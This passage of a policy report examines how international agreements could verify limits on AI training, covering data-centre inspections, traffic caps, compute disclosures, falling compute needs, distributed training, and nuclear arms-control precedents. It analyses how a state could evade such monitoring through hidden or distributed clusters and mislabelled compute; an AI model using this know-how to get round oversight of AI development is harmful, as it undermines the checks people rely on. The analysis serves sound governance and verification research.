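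Someone may find a more efficient method. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that zero-knowledge proofs could verify training without revealing its secrets. But they also say that no technical tool for verifying training exists yet, so rules based on training compute depend on developers' own reports.

FlashProve could be more useful for enforcing rules about inference. If an agreement allowed only approved models, as the hardwired pause would, proofs could confirm that an approved model had answered a request.

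### Watching the building and the traffic

Other methods do not require inspectors to see any code, data or weights. The simplest is to send inspectors to each data centre to count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart say that this could start immediately if a state let the inspectors in. It would prove that the chips were present and reveal the site's layout, but not what the chips were computing.

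The more technical methods would still need inspectors. Cankaya expects both sides to monitor who enters a data centre and which devices they touch, because seals and sensors cannot reliably stop a capable state from tampering with the equipment. The owner might also require inspectors to work in mixed teams whose members watch one another.

Inspectors might learn more from electricity use. Training keeps many chips working in step, whereas inference for customers follows demand, so the two should draw power in different patterns. Scher and Thiergart think that classifying work by its power use would be difficult if a state were trying to deceive inspectors. It might become feasible if the owner briefly let inspectors see the code, because they could then record how much power each kind of work draws over time on that hardware. The distinction between training and inference has also become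 less clear, because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its training answering questions and attempting tasks, which is inference.

Inspectors could make training impractical instead of trying to recognise it. Scher and Thiergart consider limits on network traffic especially promising. For example, a group of 128 chips might have fast connections to one another but only a slow link to the rest of the data centre. The slow link could carry users' questions and the model's answers, but it would take a long time to carry the much larger updates that chips exchange during training.

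Suppose the limit is 10 megabytes per second. A 1,000-token reply is a few kilobytes and would pass in about a millisecond. An update for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, would take about 28 hours, but chips in ordinary training exchange updates many times an hour. Inspectors would need physical access to check the cables, but they would not need to see any confidential data.

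The restriction would not stop training within a group. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months, so enforcing MIRI's limit would require smaller groups or an additional check. Training methods that exchange data less often would also weaken the restriction. Some lawful services, such as video generation, send far more data than text services do and might need exceptions.

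### Disclosures of how companies use their compute

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed something closer to a financial audit. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) suggests that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their compute among uses and have outside auditors check the figures. The aim is to support "pacing", which means deliberately delaying more capable AI. A company that had promised to spend less compute on making its models more capable could show that it had done so.

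Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain the procedure. Each company would log all its computing work. An entry would include who started the work, what type of chip it used and for how many hours, and where relevant the model and data. The log would also note whether the output later fed into training. AI systems and human reviewers would sort the entries into categories, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. In an invented example, the compute divides as follows:

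| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Research and training to make models more capable | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Idle chips | 7% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% |
| Serving customers where the output also feeds into training | 2% |

According to Lifland, auditors have to confirm that the compute they can see is being used according to the published allocation, and that the company isn't using compute they can't see. He argues that almost any rule short of switching off the chips depends on both checks, because a company could otherwise break the rule on compute that nobody was watching.

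The categories are open to dispute because, as Dean and Larsen admit, research that makes models more capable is hard to define. They count any work that does so even partly. To discourage mislabelling, each report would describe perhaps 30 projects from outside that category, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If 6% of the compute outside the category were mislabelled, a sample of 30 would have an 84% chance of including some of it, though somebody would still have to recognise the problem from the description. Auditors would also see less of some customer traffic, because companies promise certain customers not to keep their conversations.

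Dean and Larsen do not think the basic procedure could verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to misreport. They estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to mislead the auditors. The estimate comes from a new proposal rather than a trial. In the version on the project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they are not very confident in any given detail and published quickly because they consider the matter urgent.

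Disclosures with an error of 6% could show that a company had shifted its priorities, but would not be accurate enough to rule out one forbidden run. Larsen and Dean discuss a 15% cap on the compute that a company may spend on making models more capable. If the error were six percentage points, the true figure might be 21%, still far below the 66% in their example. But for a company with as much compute as Colossus 2, 6% is about 88,000 H100-equivalents, more than all of Horinger. At 40% utilisation, that hardware could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 33 days.

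### False alarms and trade secrets

Every technical check will sometimes fail for innocent reasons. Cankaya expects a working system to screen millions of tasks a day. If only one check in 100,000 failed by accident, a million checks a day would produce ten false alarms. Inspectors couldn't tell from a failed check alone whether the cause was a faulty chip, a mistake in the checking software or an attempt to cheat.

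An agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every equipment fault as a violation. Cankaya gives the example of the false belief, before the Iraq war, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Accepting every excuse could also wreck an agreement, because a violator could blame a malfunction. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to test the equipment together to learn which faults are common, and to agree in advance on steps for investigating other faults. Each step would require the owner to disclose more, until the investigators could decide whether the cause was an error or a deliberate violation.

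Sampling helps because a state that wants to cheat secretly has to evade every check. If it had a 20% chance of being caught each month, it would have about a 93% chance of being caught within a year. It would be deterred if its expected loss from being caught was greater than its expected gain from cheating. Inspectors could therefore tolerate a fairly low detection rate for any single check, provided they could tell a real violation from a fault.

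Inspectors learn most when they can see the code, data and weights, but these are the trade secrets a rival would most like to steal. Making inspections more accurate would not by itself remove this conflict. A few lines describing a better training method might be worth more to a rival than a large amount of other data, and would be easier to smuggle out.

Most designs deal with this by keeping the evidence at the owner's site. Inspectors receive only hashes, which are useless without the data behind them. Any check they request takes place in a sealed room with no outside connection, and only an agreed answer, such as "pass" or "fail", comes out. Shavit proposed a "trusted cluster" for this purpose, but Scher and Thiergart say it would be hard to achieve because both governments would have to believe that the same machines were secure.

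Cankaya tries to reduce the need for trust by separating the fast machines that rerun the work from small, simple devices that compare the results and control what leaves the room. Several of these devices, from different makers, would repeat the same calculations and check one another. A simple device is easier to inspect than a modern AI chip, though nobody has yet shown that the arrangement would withstand a capable government.

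### What is ready in late 2026

More people are now working on these problems. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May where over 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could check AI systems without unrestricted access to them. The table lists what each method could prove if it worked as intended and how far it had developed by early December 2026.

| Method | What it could prove | What inspectors would see | Main cost | Readiness |
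|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | The declared chips are present and stay there | The building and its equipment | Staff and access | Available now |
| Classifying work by power use | The pattern resembles inference or training | Power readings, and perhaps some code | Sensors and testing on each type of hardware | Research; doubtful against a state that cheats |
| Limits on network traffic | Groups of chips cannot easily train together | Cables and connections | Rewiring, and limits on some services | Design based on existing technology |
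| Recomputation | A declared task gives the declared result | Pass or fail, if the checking cluster is secure | Storage and a checking cluster | Small pilots |
| Network taps | The owner has not altered the record of the traffic | Hashes | Storage, guards and devices | Small pilots; the Oxford device is a design |
| Hardware-enabled mechanisms | A chip ran approved code or did its declared task | Signed records or hashes | New or modified chips | Basic security features on sale; Shavit's logging and sealed enclosures are designs |
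| FlashProve | A particular model gave a particular reply | The model's fingerprint and general design, the question and the reply | 70–95 times the normal chip time for each proof | Working prototype for inference only |
| Compute allocation disclosures | A company divides its compute roughly as it reports | Logs, with some private data missing | Logging and outside auditors | Proposal |

In June 2025 the UN Scientific Advisory Board said that outsiders could verify the amount of compute and its allocation, either then or in the near future. That seems right for the amount, since inspectors can count chips in a building they are allowed to enter. It is optimistic for the allocation if the owner is a state that wants to deceive inspectors. Every method except counting chips still needs either development or considerable trust in the owner.

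A government that wanted to stop large training runs today would therefore have few choices. David (in Somerville), who says he is not an expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026) that a pause would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let data centres switch back on for lawful work, making a pause much less costly.

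## Whether dangerous training will stay large enough to see

Satellites can probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but this helps only while dangerous training needs a cluster at least that large. How long that lasts depends on two quantities that people often confuse. The size of the world's largest training run has grown for more than a decade, while the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls as developers find better methods and data.

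A government that wants to watch the most advanced models needs the largest training runs to stay large, but keeping a particular danger out of reach, such as a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, requires that the compute needed to train such a model stay large. Suppose a model with that ability takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train in 2026, and the requirement falls by a factor of three each year. By 2028, the leading developers might be using ten times as much compute to train a far more capable model, and inspectors would have no trouble seeing their clusters. But anyone with the latest methods could reproduce the 2026 model with about 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a ninth of the original.

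### How large frontier runs are

Developers usually keep secret how much compute they use to train each model. But on 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took much less. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, he credited many of the recent gains to better algorithms.

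Outsiders had expected larger runs. In early 2025, Anthropic told the academic Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025). Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 were still below 10^26 FLOP.

The LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. But the word "most" in the disclosure leaves room for exceptions, and another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models probably used more. He guesses 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0 and about 1.5 × 10^27 for a run that Anthropic has postponed to January 2027. If he is right, the company's largest run is still growing quickly, but he estimated these figures from prices and hardware because Anthropic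 has not published them.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining progress. According to a Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. The developer would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. Inspectors could therefore still see its data centres, but they might have no single enormous run to look for.

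### How fast the requirement falls

Researchers express an improvement in training as a compute-equivalent gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* defines this as the compute an old method needs to reach a given level of performance, divided by the compute a new method needs. If the old method needs three times as much, the gain is three.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) compares three estimates of the gain from algorithmic progress, which put it at roughly a factor of three or four a year. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a factor of three, after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed a factor of about four.

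More recent estimates are often higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of several each year, and possibly by ten or more. The highest figure is in the title of a forum post, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*. Its author prefers the median to the average, because a few unusual models distort the average. For some levels of ability, the same data imply a yearly factor of 16 to 26. The calculation leaves out commercial models whose training compute is unknown, and the author expects this omission to make the result too low.

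An experiment on small models gave a much lower rate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on different combinations of public training recipes and data sets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two improvements were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient in six years, or a factor of 1.9 a year.

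The size of the models may explain part of the difference. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* describes tests of individual innovations, most of which gave small gains that were the same at every scale. Extrapolated to a run of 2 × 10^23 FLOP, these gains made up less than 10% of the total improvement. Most of the rest came from innovations that help more as the run gets larger, so someone with a few chips would benefit much less than is usually estimated. This helps a monitoring body only a little, because even 100 H100s could pass 2 × 10^23 FLOP in about two months.

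### What the 2026 loss figures show

In November 2026 OpenAI published a different kind of evidence. Developers first pretrain a language model, which means training it to predict the next token in a large body of text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and a perplexity of two means the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

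OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4 on the company's own code. According to 机器之心, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761, and a model OpenAI had not released by November scored 0.732. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the company's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and he expects further major abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

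In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the loss of released models (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI would need almost a year and a half to get from 0.732 to 0.70 at the earlier rate, but only about two and a half months at the later one.

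This does not mean that the compute needed for a fixed ability is falling seven times as fast. OpenAI did not publish the compute behind each model, and a developer could reach the same lower loss with ten times as much compute or with a better method and no extra compute. Using more compute would make a dangerous run easier to see, while using a better method would make it harder.

OpenAI credits the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to automated research, though AI has already helped design its newest models. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, part of the fall came from a one-time catch-up, and the fall may not continue at the same pace.

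The measurement may be less reliable than it looks. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could affect the comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, partly because OpenAI tested the models on little text. A broad index of ability also did not accelerate as sharply as loss did.

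Anthropic's figures are somewhat better evidence of rising efficiency. Its loss fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, while most of its 2026 models stayed below 10^26 FLOP. But Fable 5.2 may be one of the exceptions, and without the compute for each model nobody outside the company can calculate a yearly rate. (The two companies test on different text, so their losses are not comparable.)

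### When a run becomes too small to find

If the yearly gain were known, it would be easy to work out how long monitoring could keep a given ability out of reach. Let C be the compute needed today, S the compute that a hidden cluster can deliver before anyone finds it, and r the yearly gain:

- after t years, the run needs C ÷ r^t;
- it fits in the hidden cluster when C ÷ r^t = S, or r^t = C ÷ S;
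- taking logarithms gives t = ln(C/S) ÷ ln(r).

At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100-equivalents perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in six months. If the dangerous run needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP today, C/S is about 8.3. The run would fit within that six-month total after about 1.9 years if r is 3, and after about 0.9 years if r is 10.

These inputs are illustrative. Nobody knows how much compute a catastrophic model would need, and six months is only a guess at how long a cluster might stay hidden. The table keeps S the same and changes the other two inputs.

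| Compute needed today | Years if r = 2 | Years if r = 3 | Years if r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 4.1 | 2.6 | 1.2 |

The top row is the upper limit that Anthropic gave for most of its 2026 models. A model that took less than 6 × 10^25 FLOP would already fit. Nesov's guess for Fable 5.0 is in the second row, but he thinks methods developed since then have cut the compute needed by a factor of about three, which would put a model of that level in the top row today.

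If better detection let inspectors find clusters a tenth as large, they would gain only 2.1 years at r = 3 and one year at r = 10, whatever the starting point.

The formula probably makes a secret project look too easy in one respect, because it counts only the final run and assumes that the secret team already has the best methods and data. A team that had to discover those methods itself would need far more compute for experiments. Secrecy at the leading companies would therefore slow a hidden project, but Plan A would have companies publish their algorithms. One reply to backslashN concludes that Anthropic's disclosure makes secret projects easier than Plan A assumes, and that the pause therefore could not last as long.

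### Training across several sites

The calculation also assumes that the hidden cluster is in a single building. Distributed training could let several smaller sites work on one model, though the connections between them are much slower than those inside a data centre.

Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and each site must send an update of one byte per weight. Over a link of 10 gigabits per second, this takes 80 seconds. If each training step takes ten seconds and the sites exchange updates after every step, the chips spend almost 90% of their time waiting. Newer methods let each site train alone for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. With 500 steps between exchanges, the wait takes up less than 2% of the time.

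Companies already train models across sites connected by fast private links. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models in several data centres in 2023. Training over the ordinary internet started much smaller. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 112 H100s on three continents. By early 2026 another group had trained Covenant-72B, with 72 billion weights, over the internet. At the usual estimate of six FLOP per weight for each token of training text, that run took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is half the limit in MIRI's draft agreement but less than a hundredth of 10^26 FLOP.

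INTELLECT-1's chips were working about 83% of the time when spread across continents. If efficiency triples each year, better methods would make up for that loss in about two months. The loss might be larger for a frontier model, because INTELLECT-1 was much smaller and combining results less often can also make training less effective.

Scher and Thiergart point out that today's developers have little reason to accept the drawbacks of spreading a training run across many sites, so they concentrate their runs in a few large data centres. But a state that meant to break an agreement restricting training would have a reason to spread its run out. Inspectors would normally exempt sites too small to carry out a forbidden run alone, but such sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips each, could carry one out together. A monitoring body might therefore have to watch fairly small data centres too.

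Some authors would track chips instead of buildings, mainly because dividing a cluster among ten sites makes each building harder to recognise but doesn't reduce the number of chips somebody has to obtain. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking to remain effective as the threshold falls, because the monitoring body follows every chip separately, though diverting enough chips for a violation becomes easier.

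Controlling chip factories would eventually become less effective, because someone might be able to build a secret factory if dangerous training needed far fewer or simpler chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think such a factory would still be easier to find than the small cluster it supplied. They consider only specialised AI chips, so their conclusion would not hold if ordinary graphics cards became good enough for dangerous training.

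### What counts as one run

Compute thresholds were designed when developers used most of their training compute for pretraining. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its scores on tasks, now matters much more.

A limit based on pretraining alone would miss capability gained in later training. According to 机器之心, GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The later o3 scored 149 with a loss of 0.902, while GPT-4.5 scored only 137 with a lower loss of 0.876. A rule that set a minimum loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

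Developers rarely say how much compute they use for reinforcement learning. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* guessed in 2025 that xAI had used almost as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining for Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on three of four measures sped up around the time developers began to use more reinforcement learning and let models reason longer before answering. Because these two changes happened within a few months of each other, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, which gave models only five attempts and no outside tools.

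This makes a total in FLOP harder to define. Suppose one company pretrains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and another buys it and adds 5 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. Each run is below 10^26 FLOP, but together they total 1.1 × 10^26. A rule could add up everything that went into the final weights, but whoever writes it would have to decide whether to count the attempts the model made during reinforcement learning, the compute another model used to write the training data, and the failed experiments that led to the final method. Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN.

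A hidden project could also start from a model that someone else has pretrained, and would then need compute only for the later stages. Reinforcement learning is easier to divide among sites than pretraining, because each site can attempt tasks on its own and only occasionally needs the latest weights. Counting the chips at a hidden site would therefore give only a rough idea of what it could produce.

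Models can also gain ability after training, through inference. A model that reasons for longer, or runs as many cooperating copies, can solve problems it could not solve with a single quick answer. A training threshold would miss this gain because the model's training FLOP stays the same. Limits on inference would affect far more lawful users than limits on training.

Both leading companies have proposed measuring something else. OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stop at each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to continue. Kaplan objects that companies could make their loss look worse without harming their products, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push them to do more reinforcement learning. He would add tests of the finished model and give outside evaluators access to the company. Anthropic's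 *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also suggests reporting how a company divides its compute, how much of its research is done by AI and how well people oversee its AI agents.

Measuring a model's loss or ability would describe a developer's progress better than counting the FLOP in its largest run. But these measurements require access to the model, whereas an outsider can estimate compute from a building's power supply. They would work for companies that let evaluators in, but would not help find a hidden cluster.

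### Lower thresholds, slower research and limited time

The simplest response is to lower the threshold. Laws in California and New York use 10^26 FLOP to decide which models need the strictest safety rules, and Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. According to IT之家, McCandlish complained that an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, fell outside the rules because of the higher threshold. A lower threshold makes sense in a domestic law, because the companies it covers are known and can be required to report their training runs.

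A threshold in an international agreement would be much weaker if it were below what inspectors can detect. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^25 FLOP in about a month. The threshold would also have to fall tenfold every 2.1 years if r is 3, or every year if r is 10, to keep covering the same level of ability. Each reduction would bring more companies and universities under the agreement.

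Governments could instead try to slow the research that makes training more efficient. If r fell from 3 to 1.5, the 1.9 years in the example would become 5.2. Barnett (2025), of MIRI, observes that researchers need compute to develop and test algorithms, so limits on compute might also slow algorithmic progress. The finding that most gains depend on scale supports this, since improvements that work only in large runs are hard to discover without them. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* treats whether algorithmic progress depends on compute as central to whether AI could improve itself very quickly through software alone.

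But some useful research needs very little compute. The largest models in Patel and Han's experiment each took 10^19 FLOP to train, or about seven hours on one H100. This was enough to detect a twelvefold gain from better data. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models. Even so, no agreement could realistically monitor every experiment of that size.

AI systems that do research could make the problem worse. OpenAI thinks many rapid advances in pretraining are conceivable as soon as 2027, because simple ideas in the field have sometimes gone unnoticed for years. A government could respond by limiting how many of these systems run on monitored chips, since they need compute to run as well as to experiment. The government would have less influence over an idea once someone had published it.

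The remaining response is to accept that monitoring large clusters will work for a limited time and try to extend that time. Slower research and better chip tracking reinforce each other. If r fell to 1.5 and inspectors could also limit hidden clusters to 1,000 H100-equivalents, monitoring would work for almost 11 years instead of 1.9. With r at 10, the same improvement in tracking would give only 1.9 years.

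Researchers might use the time to learn how to control more capable models, and governments might use it to prepare defences against the abilities that would eventually spread. A contributor to Plan A expected the monitoring equipment to take one or two years to prepare, so at r = 3, at least half of the 1.9 years would pass before inspections had properly begun.

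## Whether governments would accept inspection and act on it

If training methods keep improving quickly, monitoring large clusters may be enough for only a few years. In that time, governments would have to agree on inspections and be ready to act on the findings. Nuclear arms control is the best guide to how they might behave, because the United States and the Soviet Union spent decades bargaining over how much each could see of the other's weapons.

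### Two failed bargains

In March 1946, a group advising the US State Department published the Acheson–Lilienthal report, a plan for international control of atomic energy. The group, which included Oppenheimer, did not believe inspectors alone could police national atomic industries. A plant that enriched uranium for power stations could also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors would have had to judge what its owner intended. The group therefore wanted an international authority to own or control the most dangerous facilities, including uranium mines and enrichment plants. Any country that ran its own enrichment plant would have broken the rules, whatever it planned to do with the uranium.

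Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, took a revised plan to the United Nations in June. He had added swift punishments for violators, and no country could veto them. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union was already trying to build a bomb. It wanted existing bombs banned and destroyed first and would not give up its veto, and the two sides never agreed.

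International ownership would have made violations easier to recognise, but it could not settle who should take the first risk. The same question would arise if states gave the most advanced AI work to a joint international project and banned it everywhere else, an option mentioned in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). The leading country would have to share or stop its best work before it could be sure that the others had no secret projects.

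By early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, and much of the argument was about how many on-site inspections to allow each year. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven, according to an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American publication on security policy.

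Suppose there were 50 ambiguous tremors a year and a state had hidden five tests among them. Inspectors who chose three tremors at random would have a 28% chance of visiting at least one test site, and seven visits would give them a 55% chance. They could raise both chances by choosing the most suspicious tremors instead. Neither three nor seven visits would make detection certain, and the article describes both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept.

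In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required on-site inspectors to verify. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* says the treaty banned only what could be seen. The United States and the Soviet Union continued testing underground until the early 1990s.

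Better instruments did not fully solve the political problem of getting governments to accept inspections. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes an international network of 300 stations that now detects the sound waves and particles from nuclear tests. A later treaty would ban all tests and allow inspections, but Baker found that it was not on track to enter into force. Governments that distrust each other might likewise make an agreement that limits the number or size of large data centres, which satellites can check, but does not cover what the chips inside compute.

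### Why more inspection exposes more secrets

The War on the Rocks article argues that solving one problem in AI monitoring can make another worse. Its example is a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a compute threshold before starting it, without any limit on the size of the runs.

To confirm that a run had stayed below the threshold, inspectors might want to know how many chips a site had, how they were connected, how busy they were and what they were computing. The same facts could show how quickly the inspected country could gather computing power in a crisis, where its bottlenecks were and which sites did national security work. If the two sides shared less, each would be less sure that the other was complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement could use this doubt to demand more inspections, which would expose more secrets.

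Better analysis of routine reports would help spies as well as inspectors. Software that can detect a forbidden run in the reports might also reveal how often a laboratory does experiments, especially if an analyst combined them with satellite images and job advertisements. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with more capable AI.

The article borrows a comparison from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are large, fixed and fairly distinctive, so satellites can count them. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspecting one may reveal a company's trade secrets. A large AI cluster is about as easy to see as a silo but has as many lawful uses as a fermenter.

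Nuclear agreements suggest that states will sometimes reveal a good deal about sensitive facilities. Baker notes that nearly all countries agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. He reviewed agreements to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, limit American and Soviet arsenals, and ban tests, and found that the strongest monitoring system of each type had no known major failures. However, there were only a few known attempts at serious violations, and undetected ones would not appear in the record.

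Nuclear inspectors have been able to do much of their work by measuring quantities, which reveals little about how to build a bomb. They can weigh the uranium in a store, and under New START a state could cover its warheads while the other side's inspectors counted them. Counting AI chips would reveal similarly little about how a model is built, but checking what the chips compute could expose sensitive details, much as inspecting a warhead's design would.

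Inspection methods that protect trade secrets are especially important. If inspectors received only a "pass" or "fail" from a sealed room, they could become more certain about whether a state was complying without learning much else. The War on the Rocks article argues that inspected states should be able to confirm what inspectors have collected, kept and passed on, but says it is still conjecture whether this would work against a capable state. Even a "pass" would reveal when a training run finished if it were sent right away. Sending results on a fixed timetable would hide most of that information.

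The article is therefore right about methods that collect more data, but less convincing about methods that release only an answer. Baker concludes that such methods could reduce secrecy concerns about AI to a level that states accepted in nuclear arms control. By his rough calculations, inspecting large-scale AI development would also cost about the same as nuclear inspections or less. Both conclusions assume that researchers finish the technology first, and he noted in 2023 that governments gave AI security a fairly low priority.

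Baker also found that every strong nuclear monitoring system grew out of a weaker one. He therefore recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI that governments can strengthen quickly when they are ready. Nuclear monitoring developed slowly, though. The first agreement limiting American and Soviet missiles, signed in 1972, relied on satellites, and the two countries did not agree to inspect each other's missile sites until 1987. AI inspections might not have 15 years to develop in the same way, because better training methods are spreading.

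### When cheating would not pay

Even an imperfect monitoring system can deter violations if the penalty is large enough. Let p be the chance that monitors catch a state that cheats, L what the state loses if they do, and G what it gains if they don't:

- the expected loss from cheating is pL;
- the expected gain is (1 − p)G;
- cheating does not pay if pL > (1 − p)G, or p > G ÷ (G + L).

If a government would gain as much from an undetected violation as it would lose by being caught, monitors need a better than 50% chance of catching it to deter it. If the loss is ten times the gain, a 9.1% chance is enough, but if the gain is ten times the loss, the chance must exceed about 91%. A government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting control over its rivals might value the gain so highly that no realistic monitoring system could deter it.

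Detection also has to come early. Wasil and colleagues say that monitors should ideally discover a violation before the state has gained a meaningful advantage. If monitors have a 20% chance of catching a violator each month, they need 11 months to have a 91% chance of catching it. A cluster of 30,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over three months. The chance of detection within three months is only 49%, so to deter a violation, the state's loss if caught would have to be slightly larger than its gain if not caught.

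The formula also assumes that governments punish every violation that monitors find. If they punish with probability q, and an unpunished violator keeps its gain, a violator can expect to lose by cheating only if pq > G ÷ (G + L). When the gain is ten times the loss, pq must exceed 91%, so even perfect detection is not enough if q is 80%. Raising the penalty until the loss equals the gain would lower that threshold to 50%, and monitors would then need to catch only 63% of violators. Governments might therefore deter more cheating by agreeing on a penalty they would actually impose than by buying better sensors.

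Some states would cheat out of fear. Baker notes that weak monitoring gives a state more reason to break an agreement first, because it expects its rivals to do the same. Better monitoring would reduce both this fear and the hope of getting away with a violation.

### Responding to a breach

Nuclear history gives reason to doubt that governments would act on what inspectors found. In 1992, inspectors discovered that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their measurements. The International Atomic Energy Agency reported the country to the UN Security Council the following year. After a decade of negotiations and a partial freeze, North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. It tested a bomb in 2006, 14 years after the inspectors' discovery.

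Governments have also struggled to punish violations by large powers. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that a 1987 treaty had banned. Russia denied it and kept the missile, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. If the United States or China broke an AI agreement, it could veto any Security Council punishment, the same problem Baruch had feared. The other side would have to respond on its own, perhaps by restricting trade or resuming its own training.

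Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher response in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that a state bidding for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals might begin with spying and covert sabotage and, if those failed, turn to open cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it already describes relations between the major powers. This form of deterrence needs no treaty, and successful sabotage would deprive a cheating state of its gain as well as impose a loss.

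The proposal depends on each state being able to see what its rivals are doing. Suppose one in 20 suspicious sites has a dangerous project, and an intelligence agency recognises 90% of dangerous projects but also accuses 10% of innocent sites. Only 32% of its accusations would be correct [0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.095)], so a government that attacked every accused site would hit an innocent one about two times out of three.

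However, a threat of sabotage could make inspections more attractive. A country with nothing to hide would have a strong reason to let inspectors confirm it, because a rival might otherwise attack by mistake. The threat would do less to deter a project small enough to escape notice or quick enough to finish before anyone decided how to respond.

### What officials can see today

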